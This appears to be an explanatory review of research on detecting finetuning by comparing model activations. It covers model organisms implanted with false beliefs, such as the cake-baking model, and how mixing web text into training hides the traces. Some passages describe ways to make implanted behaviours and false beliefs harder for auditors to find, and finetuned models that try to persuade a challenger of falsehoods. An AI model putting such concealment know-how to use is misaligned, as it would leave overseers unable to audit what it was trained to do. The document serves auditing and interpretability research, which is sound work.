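# Detecting finetuning traces when the finetuning data was mixed with pretraining data

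## Finetuning, mixing ratios and the comparison of two models

Finetuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. This changes the numbers inside the model, so anyone with copies from before and after can compare them to try to work out what the dataset contained. Researchers call this model diffing. It is often easy when the dataset covers one narrow subject, because the training leaves traces that simple tools can detect even when the model processes unrelated text. Mixing ordinary web text into the dataset weakens those traces. A few experiments have tested how much an investigator can still recover, which matters to anyone who has to judge a model without knowing how its developer trained it.

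Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed list), a language model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous quantity of general text, mostly from the web. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make the tokens that came next slightly more probable. Finetuning makes the same kind of adjustments using other data.

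Here, "base model" means the model before the finetuning under study. Much of the field uses the term only for a model that has had no training beyond pretraining, but in most of the relevant experiments the base model is already a chat model, which its developer has trained to answer users. The finetuned model is the result of the additional training.

### A model trained on false baking advice

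To test a detection method, researchers need a model whose training is known exactly, so they build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a known behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) describes them as simplified proxies for the undesired behaviours, such as deception, that models develop without anyone intending it. The paper calls the implanted behaviour a quirk. A quirk can be harmless, like the paper's example of a preference for Italian food, because the test is only whether a method finds it.

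Several experiments use a model organism with false beliefs about baking cakes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) lists seven false facts for its version: bakers should heat the oven to 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), use butter straight from the freezer, add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, put olive oil and vinegar in the batter, finish the batter with boiling water, move the baked cake directly into the freezer, and serve it warm. Szablewski and colleagues count eight in theirs, so the two groups' results on "the cake model" come from slightly different models.

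The usual way to implant such facts is synthetic document finetuning (SDF). *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) starts from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true, with supporting reasons. A language model proposes types of document that might exist in that world, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, then ideas for particular documents of each type. It writes each document and revises it after a round of criticism. The paper then finetunes a chat model on these documents as if they were more pretraining text. The model learns to predict each document token by token, without being shown questions paired with the desired answers. The finetuning uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

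Their main runs use 40,000 such documents per false fact, at roughly 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. Fewer documents can be enough. In their tests, between 2,000 and 10,000 documents typically implanted the false fact, with less plausible facts needing more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trains 25 models on one fact each, using 10,000 documents per model.

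A successful model organism applies the false claim about 450 degrees in related tasks as well as reciting it. Slocum and colleagues test this by asking the cake model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, and checking whether the false temperature affects the result. With SDF it often does, although claims that contradict basic science are less robust when someone challenges them. These tests matter for mixing because the loss of a trace is a much more interesting result if the behaviour remains.

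### One sentence through both models

We can use the sentence "Bake the cake at 350 degrees" as an example, treating each word and the number as one token (real models often split numbers into digits). The base model and the cake model both receive "Bake the cake at" and predict what comes next.

Each model turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position using the positions before it. By the middle of the stack, the vector at "at" can carry a good deal more than a preposition; it may reflect that the text concerns a cake and that a temperature is due. These intermediate vectors are the activations. Minder and colleagues write $\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}_{\ell,j}$ for the base model's activation after layer $\ell$ at position $j$, and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}}_{\ell,j}$ for the finetuned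 model's. The activation difference is

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}_{\ell,j} = \mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}}_{\ell,j} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}_{\ell,j}.$$

The subtraction is meaningful only if both models read the same text and the investigator takes the activations from the same layer and position in each. If finetuning on the baking documents had not changed how the model processes "Bake the cake at", the difference would be a vector of zeros.

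After the last layer, each model converts its vector at "at" into one score for every token on the list. These scores are the logits. They can be any positive or negative number, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}},$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and the sum runs over the whole list. To keep the arithmetic small, pretend that the list holds only "350" and "450". With invented figures, the two models might look like this:

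| Model | Logit of "350" | Logit of "450" | Probability of "350" | Probability of "450" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.0 | 1.8 | 90% | 10% |
| Finetuned | 2.4 | 3.8 | 20% | 80% |

Finetuning raised the logit of "450" by 2.0 and lowered that of "350" by 1.6. Only the gap between the logits affects the probabilities, so adding 5 to both of a model's logits would leave its probabilities unchanged. An investigator can compare two models by their weights, activations, logits or output text, and a difference that is obvious in one of these may be hard to see in another.

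### Kullback–Leibler divergence

To say how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

Each token contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, weighted by its probability under $P$. The total is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

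Let $P$ be the finetuned model and $Q$ the base model in the table. Then "350" contributes $0.2 \ln(0.2/0.9) = -0.30$ and "450" contributes $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.66$, for a divergence of 1.36 nats. The divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two models gives 1.15 nats, so a reported value means little without knowing which model was $P$.

One usually averages the divergence over many positions in a reference corpus, the text on which both models run. The choice of corpus can make a large change look tiny. Suppose that one position in a thousand calls for an oven temperature and that the models agree perfectly everywhere else. The average divergence is then only about 0.0014 nats, even though the cake model still gives the wrong temperature four times out of five.

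### How much is in the mix

A mixing ratio compares the amount of finetuning data with the amount of unrelated data, in that order. At 1:2 there is twice as much unrelated text as finetuning text. For a ratio of 1:$r$, the finetuning share of the whole is $1/(1+r)$. Minder and colleagues keep 40,000 finetuning documents throughout and add documents from C4, a public collection of web text:

| Ratio | C4 documents added | Total documents | Finetuning share |
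|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 0 | 40,000 | 100% |
| 1:0.1 | 4,000 | 44,000 | 91% |
| 1:1 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 50% |
| 1:2 | 80,000 | 120,000 | 33% |

Dilution lowers the finetuning share by adding other text, so the model still trains on every baking document at every ratio. Training on fewer baking documents would also lower the share, but it would give the model less to learn from. Dilution increases the total amount of training. The model at 1:2 trains on three times as much text as the model at 1:0, so the two differ in both mixing ratio and total training text.

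These ratios dilute the finetuning data only mildly compared with pretraining, where any one subject is a tiny fraction of the total. Slocum and colleagues typically train on eight documents at a time. With random shuffling, a batch of eight contains no baking documents only 0.4% of the time at 1:1, and about 4% of the time at 1:2. So nearly every weight update still pushes the model somewhat towards cakes, but other text also influences the same update. At 1:0.1, almost half of the batches contain only baking documents.

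The ratios count documents, which differ in length. If the added web pages averaged 1,000 tokens and the synthetic documents 500, a 1:1 ratio of synthetic documents to web pages would be 1:2 in tokens. The unrelated data also doesn't have to be pretraining text. Szablewski and colleagues use a 1:1 ratio in all their mixed models, adding C4 for the models they train on documents and HelpSteer3, a dataset of chat responses, for the rest.

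### Why anyone would mix

The oldest reason for mixing in other data is to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on one subject alone can lose abilities it had before. Researchers who study how models learn one thing after another have long countered it this way. Minder and colleagues took the idea of mixing from that literature, though in their own experiment they measured traces and the strength of the false belief, not general ability.

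People who build model organisms also mix in pretraining data to make the finetuning less obvious. Slocum and colleagues found that a model finetuned only on synthetic documents tends to bring up the implanted fact unprompted. For example, a model with false beliefs about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentions the drug in an answer about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Catching such a model is a weak test of an auditing method. Adding an equal number of C4 documents reduced the habit. It worked even better to put a short tag in front of every synthetic document and exclude the tag itself from training, so that the model learns to produce the false material mainly after seeing the tag. Even with both measures, the models mentioned the implanted subject somewhat more often than the base model did. Minder and colleagues advise builders of model organisms to mix in as much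 unrelated data as they can while the model still acquires the intended behaviour.

Commercial developers also seldom train a model on only one kind of data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic aligns Claude, its family of language models, using synthetic documents about the principles Claude should follow, example responses to hard questions, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better attempts at tasks. Comparing the model before and after all this training would show the combined effects of every part. This is good evidence against treating a cake model as typical of commercial training, but weaker evidence about dilution itself, because the different kinds of data are largely used in successive stages rather than mixed together at a known ratio.

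### What an investigator can hope to find

"Detecting" finetuning can mean establishing that someone changed the model, identifying the subject of the training data, or recovering the exact behaviour the model learned. Success at one is only weak evidence of success at the others.

For anyone who has both models, the easiest thing to establish is that the model has changed. A single differing weight is enough to show this, as is a KL divergence above zero, provided that both models ran under identical conditions. But developers constantly finetune models for ordinary purposes, so an auditor learns very little from the fact of a change alone.

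An investigator can identify the subject of the finetuning data only if the differences between the two models relate to it. If comparing the models on news articles repeatedly produces "oven", "batter" and "culinary", the finetuning data was probably about baking. The investigator can't tell from these words whether the baking advice was good, because a model trained on sound recipes could well produce the same words.

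In the cake case, the exact behaviour is the instruction to bake at 450 degrees, together with the other six facts. Minder and colleagues build this distinction into the scale, from 1 to 5, on which they grade descriptions of a model's training. A rough topic gets a 2. For a model trained on documents about rising productivity at Mercedes, "business strategy" would be enough. A 3 requires the exact topic and at least one of the key facts in loose form. A 5 requires more than three quarters of the facts in loose form and at least a quarter of them exactly. For the seven cake facts, that means at least six in loose form and at least two exactly. On their scale for models trained on bad medical advice, "medicine" gets a 2, and the investigator has to add that something about the training is unsafe to reach a 4. They count any grade of 2 or more as identifying the broad objective, so a success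 rate on that basis may include an investigator who noticed the medicine but missed that the advice is harmful.

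## Traces left by narrow finetuning without mixing

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., ICLR 2026) provides a baseline for judging how much mixing hides. Its main experiments use models finetuned on narrow data alone. Minder and colleagues ran each finetuned model and its base model on ordinary web text unrelated to the finetuning. They could usually identify the subject of the finetuning from the differences between the two models' activations.

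### Averaging the difference over unrelated text

They call their method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It requires access to the activations of both models and a supply of general text, but none of the finetuning data. Both models read the same 10,000 web texts. At the middle layer (layer 14 in a model with 28), the researchers take the activation difference at each of the first five tokens and average it over the texts, one position at a time:

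$$\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\boldsymbol\delta_j(x_i),\qquad j=0,\dots,4,$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th text. This leaves five vectors, one for each position.

Averaging matters because the activation difference on any single text combines a part that depends on the text with a part that would be there whatever the text was. On a football report, for example, the first part reflects the football content. This part changes from text to text and mostly cancels out in the average. If the changes are independent, averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks them by a factor of about 100 (the square root of 10,000), while the constant part keeps its full size. A shift towards baking that is too faint to notice on one football report can therefore stand out in the average.

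Minder and colleagues also checked token positions beyond the first five, up to the 128th, in three of the smaller models. The most informative position varied with the model and the finetuning data. Later positions generally carried less information, but still some.

### Turning the vectors into words

Each average difference is a list of a few thousand numbers, which a reader can't interpret directly, so ADL converts it into words in three ways.

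The logit lens is the simplest. It treats the difference as if it were the vector at the end of the model, and applies the model's own last step to it:

$$p_j = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\mathbf W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}_j)\right).$$

Here "norm" is the model's final rescaling of the vector, and $\mathbf W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which turns a vector into one logit per token. The output is the tokens with the highest probabilities.

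This shortcut skips half the layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which uses ADL to look for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off), points out that the logit lens assumes the middle of the model represents things in the same way as the end. The paper therefore adds a variant, ADL-J, which first multiplies the difference by a matrix that estimates how a small shift at the middle layer would change the vector at the last layer, so that the decoding reflects the difference's effect on the rest of the model.

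Patchscope, the second readout in the original method, uses the model's remaining layers for this conversion. The finetuned model receives a prompt that repeats a few arbitrary words ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark. At the middle layer, the researchers replace the activation at the question mark with $\lambda\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}_j$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength, and record the model's probabilities for the next token. Because the prompt repeats each word, a vector that stands for something like "cake" makes "cake" a likely next token.

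Words in the prompt tend to appear in the output, so Minder and colleagues use three prompts with different words and keep only the tokens that rank in the top 16,384 for all three. The results also depend on the strength of the difference, so they rescale it to the typical length of the finetuned model's activations at that layer and try 30 multipliers from 0.5 to 200. GPT-5 mini then picks the multiplier whose tokens are most closely related in meaning.

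For the cake model built on Gemma 3 1B, the most probable token was "Culinary", at about 52%. "Masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science" were also near the top. The output was messier for a model that had acquired a preference for cats. Its top token was an arrow, which also appears in the prompt, and "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were lower in the top ten.

The third readout is steering. While the finetuned model writes an answer, the researchers add $\alpha\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}_j$ to its activations at every position, which exaggerates whatever the finetuning added. They search for the largest $\alpha$ at which another language model still judges at least eight of ten sample answers coherent. The prompts are ordinary requests, such as one for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The steered cake model responded to that request with a title, "Science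 in a Glass: Cake Baking Method", and a model finetuned on risky financial advice responded with "Triple the risk to make returns?"

The middle layer is a compromise between finding tokens related to the finetuning and steering the model. In a test on two models at four depths, the share of such tokens rose towards the last layer, while steering worked best in the middle.

### Thirty-three model organisms

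The cake model is one of 33 in the study. These are built on seven underlying models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the "B" in their names stands for billions).

| Type | What the model trained on | Underlying models | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | Synthetic documents for one of five false claims | Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B | 20 |
| Emergent misalignment | Bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 6 |
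| Subliminal learning | Number sequences that instil a love of cats | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 |
| Taboo | Games in which the model hints at a secret word | Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 9B | 6 |

(The paper's text gives the smaller Llama as 8B, but its figures and appendix give 1B.)

Besides the claims about cakes and Relyvrio, the false facts are that Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 (they rejected it), that Roman concrete grows stronger by absorbing methane, and that human reviewers routinely skip code that follows the comment "ignore below". Emergent misalignment means that models trained on bad advice in one area tend to behave badly in unrelated areas. The cat model is the oddest case because its training data contains only numbers and no mention of cats.

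Minder and colleagues score the word lists by token relevance. GPT-5 mini receives a description of the finetuning, the 100 most frequent tokens in the finetuning data (excluding common English ones) and the top 20 tokens from a readout. It judges the relevance of each of the 20 three times, in shuffled order, and a token counts only if it is judged relevant every time. The score is the percentage of tokens that count at the best of the five positions. With Patchscope, the average score ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the model and the type of organism. The logit lens showed the same pattern less strongly. As a control, Minder and colleagues ran the same procedure on each model's average activations instead of the difference between them, and found far fewer relevant tokens.

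A separate model turned the texts into vectors, and steering was scored by how closely the vectors aligned. Steered answers were much closer to the finetuning data than ordinary answers from the same finetuned model. The comparison excluded the cat model because its finetuning data was lists of numbers, which answers such as a joke about a barista don't much resemble.

Most of these models were finetuned with LoRA, but the weights it adds do not seem to cause the traces. When Minder and colleagues retrained three models on three of the false facts while adjusting all the weights, the traces became slightly stronger. In Gemma 3 1B, they were so strong that relevant tokens appeared in the finetuned model's average activations even without subtracting the base model's.

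### What an interpretability agent could work out

A list of baking words is easy to interpret if you already know that the finetuning was about cakes. Minder and colleagues therefore gave the readouts to an interpretability agent, GPT-5, instructed to work out what the finetuning was for without any hint of the subject. The agent received the top 20 tokens from the logit lens and Patchscope at each of the five positions, plus a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 prompts. It could then send a limited number of prompts to both the base and the finetuned model and compare their replies. A second agent had the same instructions and the unsteered answers, but no ADL results. GPT-5 mini graded the final descriptions from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the grades over five runs.

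| Agent | Prompts to the two models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% of organisms | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With ADL and five prompts, the agent identified the broad subject of the finetuning for 30 of the 33 models. The best agent without ADL did so for only 13 (39%), even with 50 prompts. Some of those 13 were taboo models, which are easy to identify because they openly play their guessing game when someone talks to them. With ADL, the agent identified the cat model's preference for cats before sending any prompts.

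The 1% is strange because one model out of 33 is already 3%. It may be a share of separate runs (2 out of 165 would round to 1%), but the paper doesn't explain it. The abstract's claim that ADL makes the agent "over 30 times better" at finding specific details seems to rest on this small number, so a slight change in it would change the ratio a lot. When the researchers repeated the test with a weaker agent, GPT-5 Chat, 60% of the descriptions with ADL earned a grade of 4 or more, against 6% without it, which is a ratio of ten from a single run. The gap at grade 2 was wider than before, at 97% against 12%. ADL clearly helps a great deal, but the data don't support a multiplier as precise as 30.

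The agent was worse at identifying the exact behaviour. It described the cake model on Gemma 3 1B as finetuned for "technical culinary instruction" with an emphasis on scientific cooking terms, which received a score of 3. For three of the six models trained on harmful advice, the agent could reliably tell from the ADL results alone that something was wrong with the data or the behaviour.

### Language models as graders

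Language models pick the Patchscope multiplier, judge the steered text, mark the tokens and grade the descriptions, so the results depend on those models being reliable. Minder and colleagues checked this by repeating each task with other language models, mostly Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on some or all of the organisms. For three of the tasks they report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. For the fourth they report the correlation between two graders.

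| Task | Agreement between graders |
|---|---|
| Marking tokens as relevant | alpha 0.65 |
| Choosing the Patchscope multiplier | alpha 0.55 |
| Finding the strongest coherent steering | correlation 0.93 |
| Grading the agent's description | alpha 0.81 |

The agent's grades are fairly reliable, but any particular token relevance score is imprecise because it depends on the grader. Of the three graders, GPT-5 mini, which graded the main results, marked the most tokens as relevant and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the fewest, so a figure such as 80% would probably be lower with a stricter grader. Under all three, however, the activation difference produced many more relevant tokens than the average activations used as controls.

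The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the grades that three graders gave two agents (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Access to ADL raised the grades more than any other factor they considered, and the choice of agent or grader had no effect distinguishable from zero.

These checks compare language models with one another, so they would miss a mistake that all of the models make. Two of the five false facts also appear in the graders' instructions, which could inflate the scores. The prompt for choosing the Patchscope multiplier includes a worked example in which the right answer is the list "bake", "cake", "oven", "mix", "sugar", "recipe" and "delicious", and the prompt for marking tokens uses the Relyvrio claim as an example. This overlap can't explain the whole result, because the tokens themselves come from the finetuned model and the method also works for cats and risky investments,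 which neither prompt mentions.

### Why the trace appears on unrelated text

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes a model finetuned on baking documents to represent baking even when it reads unrelated text, such as a football report. Overfitting means that the model has learned something that helps on its training data but hurts elsewhere. Because every finetuning document is about cakes, the model can lower its prediction error by always favouring cake-related text, whatever the opening tokens are, and nothing in the training data penalises it for doing so.

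If this account is right, the constant push should help the model predict finetuning documents and make it slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. To test this, the researchers removed the push and measured how the model's loss changed. The loss at a position is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 80% gives a loss of 0.22, and 10% gives 2.30, so a lower loss means a better prediction.

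Removing the push means editing the finetuned model's activations along one direction only. Let $\mathbf P$ be the matrix that extracts the part of a vector lying along $\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}$:

$$\mathbf P = \frac{\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}\,\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}^{\top}}{\lVert\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}\rVert^2},\qquad \tilde{\mathbf h}^{\text{ft}} = \mathbf P\,\mathbf h^{\text{base}} + (\mathbf I-\mathbf P)\,\mathbf h^{\text{ft}}.$$

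The edited activation takes its component along $\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}$ from the base model and everything else from the finetuned model. In two dimensions, suppose that $\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}$ points along the first axis, the base model's activation is (1, 4) and the finetuned model's is (5, 6). The edited activation is then (1, 6). The researchers made this replacement at every position in the middle layer, ran the remaining layers, and subtracted the original loss from the new one. A positive difference means that the edit made the model's predictions worse.

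The test covered Qwen3 1.7B, the small Llama and Gemma 3 1B, with results averaged over three false facts. On the finetuning documents, the edit raised the loss of all three models, as the first prediction requires. On web text, removing the push lowered the loss of Qwen and Llama. This second result is more telling. Almost any account would predict that information about cakes helps with documents about cakes, but only something like overfitting predicts that removing it improves predictions on ordinary text.

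Gemma was the exception, as its loss on web text rose slightly after the edit. As a control, Minder and colleagues repeated the edit along 64 other directions, each the difference between two randomly chosen activations of the base model. These edits had almost no effect on Qwen and Llama, but they raised Gemma's loss about as much as the edit along $\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}$ did. Their explanation is that finetuning had moved Gemma's activations so far from the base model's that pasting in base values along any direction disrupts the model. This is plausible, but it leaves the second prediction untested for Gemma. The first prediction held for Gemma, since the effect on finetuning documents was still well above the control. The full pattern of overfitting therefore appears in two of the three models, all of which are small.

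The random-direction control has a weakness. By construction, the two models consistently differ along $\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}$, but they may barely differ along a random direction. Restoring the base model's values along $\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}$ therefore undoes more of the finetuning, so a larger effect is expected. The difference in edit size doesn't explain why the effect has opposite signs on the two kinds of text, and the overfitting account depends on those opposite signs.

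Two other experiments fit this account, though neither settles it. Training Qwen3 1.7B on fewer documents weakened the traces, but also weakened the false belief. The researchers also removed the five average differences from the middle layer during finetuning, so that the model couldn't use those directions while it learned. This reduced the traces only modestly, and the agent's grades fell for just one of three models. If the cake direction existed only in that layer, blocking it should have worked better. Training on this data rewards a constant bias towards cakes however the model represents it, so a more direct remedy is to change the data, as the researchers did by mixing in web text.

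### Chat training and broader subjects

If overfitting causes the traces, finetuning on varied data should leave far fewer readable ones. The most common example is chat training, which turns a pretrained model into a chat model. Minder and colleagues compared Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B before and after chat training. They found no clear trace in the tokens or the steered text, with one apparent exception. For Qwen, the grader marked seven Chinese tokens at one position as relevant, including phrases meaning "under the condition" and "on this basis", but none at the other four positions.

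Seven out of 20 is a token relevance of 35%, well within the range that the narrow models produced. The score is the best of five positions, so a single odd list can make it fairly high, and 35% is weak evidence unless the tokens themselves are also examined.

Chat training covers every subject, so it is also hard to say which tokens would be relevant to it. The developers haven't released their training data, so the researchers used a public chat dataset as a stand-in and gave the grader a generic description of what chat training does. A lens that detects topics may have nothing to detect here, even if chat training leaves some other constant trace. The researchers conclude only that this type of trace either doesn't exist after chat training or is harder to detect. The traces of narrow finetuning remain readable even when the finetuned model is compared with the purely pretrained model,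 so that the difference also includes the chat training.

Finetuning a model for a whole field is narrower than chat training but broader than teaching it false baking tips. The researchers tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a model that accepts images as well as text, which another group had finetuned to answer questions about biomedical images, food, or satellite and aerial photographs. The traces almost disappeared from the token lists, but a small effect remained in the steered text, which was enough for the agent to describe the finetuning in some cases. The agent did clearly better with ADL and no prompts to the models than without ADL and with 50 prompts.

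The agent with ADL results did worse when it was allowed five prompts, performing about as well as the agents without those results. It could send only text, and it tended to waste its prompts by describing an imaginary picture and asking both models to describe it back, which they did similarly. The researchers got a clearer difference by typing "Tell me about this image" without attaching one. The base model usually refused, while the finetuned model often described something from its specialist field.

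The examples in these three datasets are less alike than those in the narrow datasets, which could explain the fainter traces. But the models also trained on images, while ADL tested them only on text, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop comes from the broader subject matter.

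## The first mixing experiment: ratios from 1:0 to 1:2

If overfitting causes these traces, adding ordinary web text to the training set should weaken them. A model biased towards baking on every input would predict web pages badly, so training on them would reduce the bias. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a test of this idea on Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Minder and colleagues trained each model on 40,000 synthetic documents about one false fact, varying the ratio of synthetic documents to web text from 1:0 to 1:2, and then applied ADL as before.

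The results are averages over several false facts. The paper gives the number as five in a caption, but a footnote names only three (the claims about cakes, the Kansas vote and Relyvrio). Three is more likely, because the researchers used the same three in other experiments on these models, and their follow-up on the 1:2 models also averages over three.

### Results in each model

Even the smallest amount of web text, a ratio of 1:0.1, made the traces much weaker, although ten of every eleven documents still concerned the false fact. With more web text, the results differed between models.

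| Model | Traces as web text increases | Steered text at 1:2 | Belief in the false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Weaken steadily, but some relevant tokens remain at every ratio | Near baseline | Falls somewhat |
| Gemma 3 1B | Weaken steadily | Near baseline | Falls somewhat |
| Llama 3.2 1B | At baseline from 1:0.1 | Near baseline | Falls clearly |

The baselines are the same as in the unmixed experiments. For tokens, the baseline is the models' average activations, and for steering, it is the finetuned model's ordinary answers. The token baseline is slightly noisy, as the base model's score varies a little between ratios even though the model is the same each time. Minder and colleagues attribute this variation to the language model that does the grading. Small differences between neighbouring ratios therefore mean little.

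The traces must have faded because mixing changed the direction of the average activation difference, not simply because it made the difference shorter. Patchscope and steering both rescale this difference to the typical length of an activation, so a short vector that still pointed towards baking would produce much the same words as a long one. Perhaps the baking part shrank until other constant differences, such as a general shift towards web prose, outweighed it.

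Some trace of the finetuning should remain at the start of a text. At 1:2, a third of the training documents concern the false fact, so without any context the model should give a one-in-three probability to the text being about baking. A few words of a football report should rule that out, but ADL uses only the first five tokens, where the model has very little context. This fits Qwen's leftover tokens. It fits Llama poorly, because Llama's trace had already disappeared at 1:0.1, where the odds that a text concerns the false fact are still ten to one before any context. Something else probably happened in Llama, and its weaker belief in the false facts may help explain it.

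The interpretability agent also did badly. At 1:1, no agent averaged a grade above 2 in any setting, whereas without mixing, the agent with ADL had usually identified the broad subject. Individual runs could still have succeeded, since a grade of 2 counts as naming the rough topic. For example, five runs graded 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 would average 1.8, and three of them would be successes. The finding applies only to these agents and the evidence they had. Diff Mining, which compares the two models' logits, works better on the same kind of organism.

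The steering scores may exaggerate the effect of mixing. Minder and colleagues also measured the similarity among the training documents, which fell as they added web pages, so they evidently counted the web pages as finetuning data. If they compared the steered text with that mixture, even a perfect imitation of a baking document would score lower at 1:2 than at 1:0, because two thirds of the comparison texts would be web pages. The agent's grades don't have this problem, since the grader uses a description of the false fact.

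### False Fact Alignment

If a model no longer believes the false fact, the loss of the trace is hardly surprising. Minder and colleagues measured belief with a score called False Fact Alignment (FFA), the mean of three tests from earlier work on SDF:

- A multiple-choice question offers one answer that fits the truth (350°F) and one that fits the false claim (450°F).
- An open question asks about the subject, and a language model judges which version the reply supports. It discards ambiguous replies.
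- A comparison presents two full descriptions, one of the real world and one of a world in which the claim is true, and asks the model to reason about which is more likely.

Because FFA is a mean, it can hide a change in one of its components. A model that scores 90%, 80% and 40% has the same FFA as one that scores 70% on every component, but the first model favors the false fact much less often when the true one is presented beside it.

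All three tests also mention the subject directly, so they reveal little about whether the model uses the false fact elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues compared training sets of 40,000 texts each, ranging from paraphrases of a single description to documents written from many different prompts. More variety made little difference on direct questions but greatly improved performance on tests where the false fact matters only indirectly, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. A mixed model could therefore keep its FFA while using the false fact less in indirect tasks like these.

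In Llama, FFA fell along with the traces. Qwen and Gemma showed the same trade-off, but Minder and colleagues describe it as considerably less pronounced. They plot the scores without printing the values, so readers can rank the models but can't tell exactly how much FFA each one lost.

Dilution therefore partly undid Llama's finetuning. A model that has learned less about the false fact has less of a trace to detect, so the missing trace is poor evidence that web text can hide a belief. Qwen and Gemma are better evidence for hiding, because they lost most of the readable trace but kept more of the belief. Even for these two models, FFA and token relevance are different scales, and a 20-point drop on one has no fixed equivalent on the other. A fairer test would compare a mixed model with an unmixed one that shows the trained behaviour equally strongly. Later tests of this kind at 1:1 produced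 contrary results.

Mixing weakened the behaviour less in models finetuned on bad advice. Minder and colleagues retrained their medical, sports and financial models with added conversations from UltraChat, a public chat dataset. They measured how often answers scoring above 50 for coherence scored below 30 for alignment. The added conversations lowered this rate slightly for some subjects, but the subject itself affected it far more. Financial advice produced the most misaligned answers and medical advice the fewest, with or without UltraChat. Coherence also changed little, so it doesn't explain the lower rates.

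The traces of bad advice weakened but didn't disappear. The agent with ADL still earned higher grades than the best agent without ADL, which could send 50 prompts. In these models, mixing in chat data hid part of the finetuning but undid little of it. The experiment compared only mixed and unmixed data, so it can't show whether more chat data would have hidden the rest.

### How firmly a belief can hold at 1:1

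Mixing does not inevitably cause the loss of belief seen in Llama. Slocum and colleagues' standard recipe mixes the finetuning data 1:1 with C4, and it often produces beliefs that are hard to dislodge. They used it to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B.

They tested the resulting models' beliefs in several ways. Telling a model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles lowered its belief only slightly. When Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns of conversation pointing out contradictions and arguing for the truth, the finetuned models mostly kept their position and often tried to persuade Claude of it. The models also tended to miss the error when asked to criticise a passage that contained the false claim.

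Beliefs in the least plausible facts were less robust. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

Slocum and colleagues also gave a finetuned Qwen3 32B up to about 1,200 tokens to think critically before answering, and found a negligible effect on belief. In one transcript about cakes, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice but still answered 450°F.

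*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trains models to believe false facts listed in their prompt. These beliefs were stronger than those produced by prompting the original model, but models abandoned them more easily under repeated challenge than beliefs from ordinary SDF.

Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with probes, simple classifiers meant to distinguish true statements from false ones using only the models' activations. They trained the probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted facts. For all but the most implausible facts, the probes tended to classify the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false.

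In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but failed on all the claims about events after the model's original training data ends and on three of the five about recent events before that date. An investigator could conceivably use such a probe on a diluted model, but only to check a claim they already suspect, and ADL is meant for the stage before they have one.

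These results show that strong belief is possible with a 1:1 mixture. Unlike the mixing experiment, however, this recipe puts the masked tag in front of every synthetic document, so the results don't isolate the effect of the web text. The main model is also about 70 times as large as Llama 3.2 1B.

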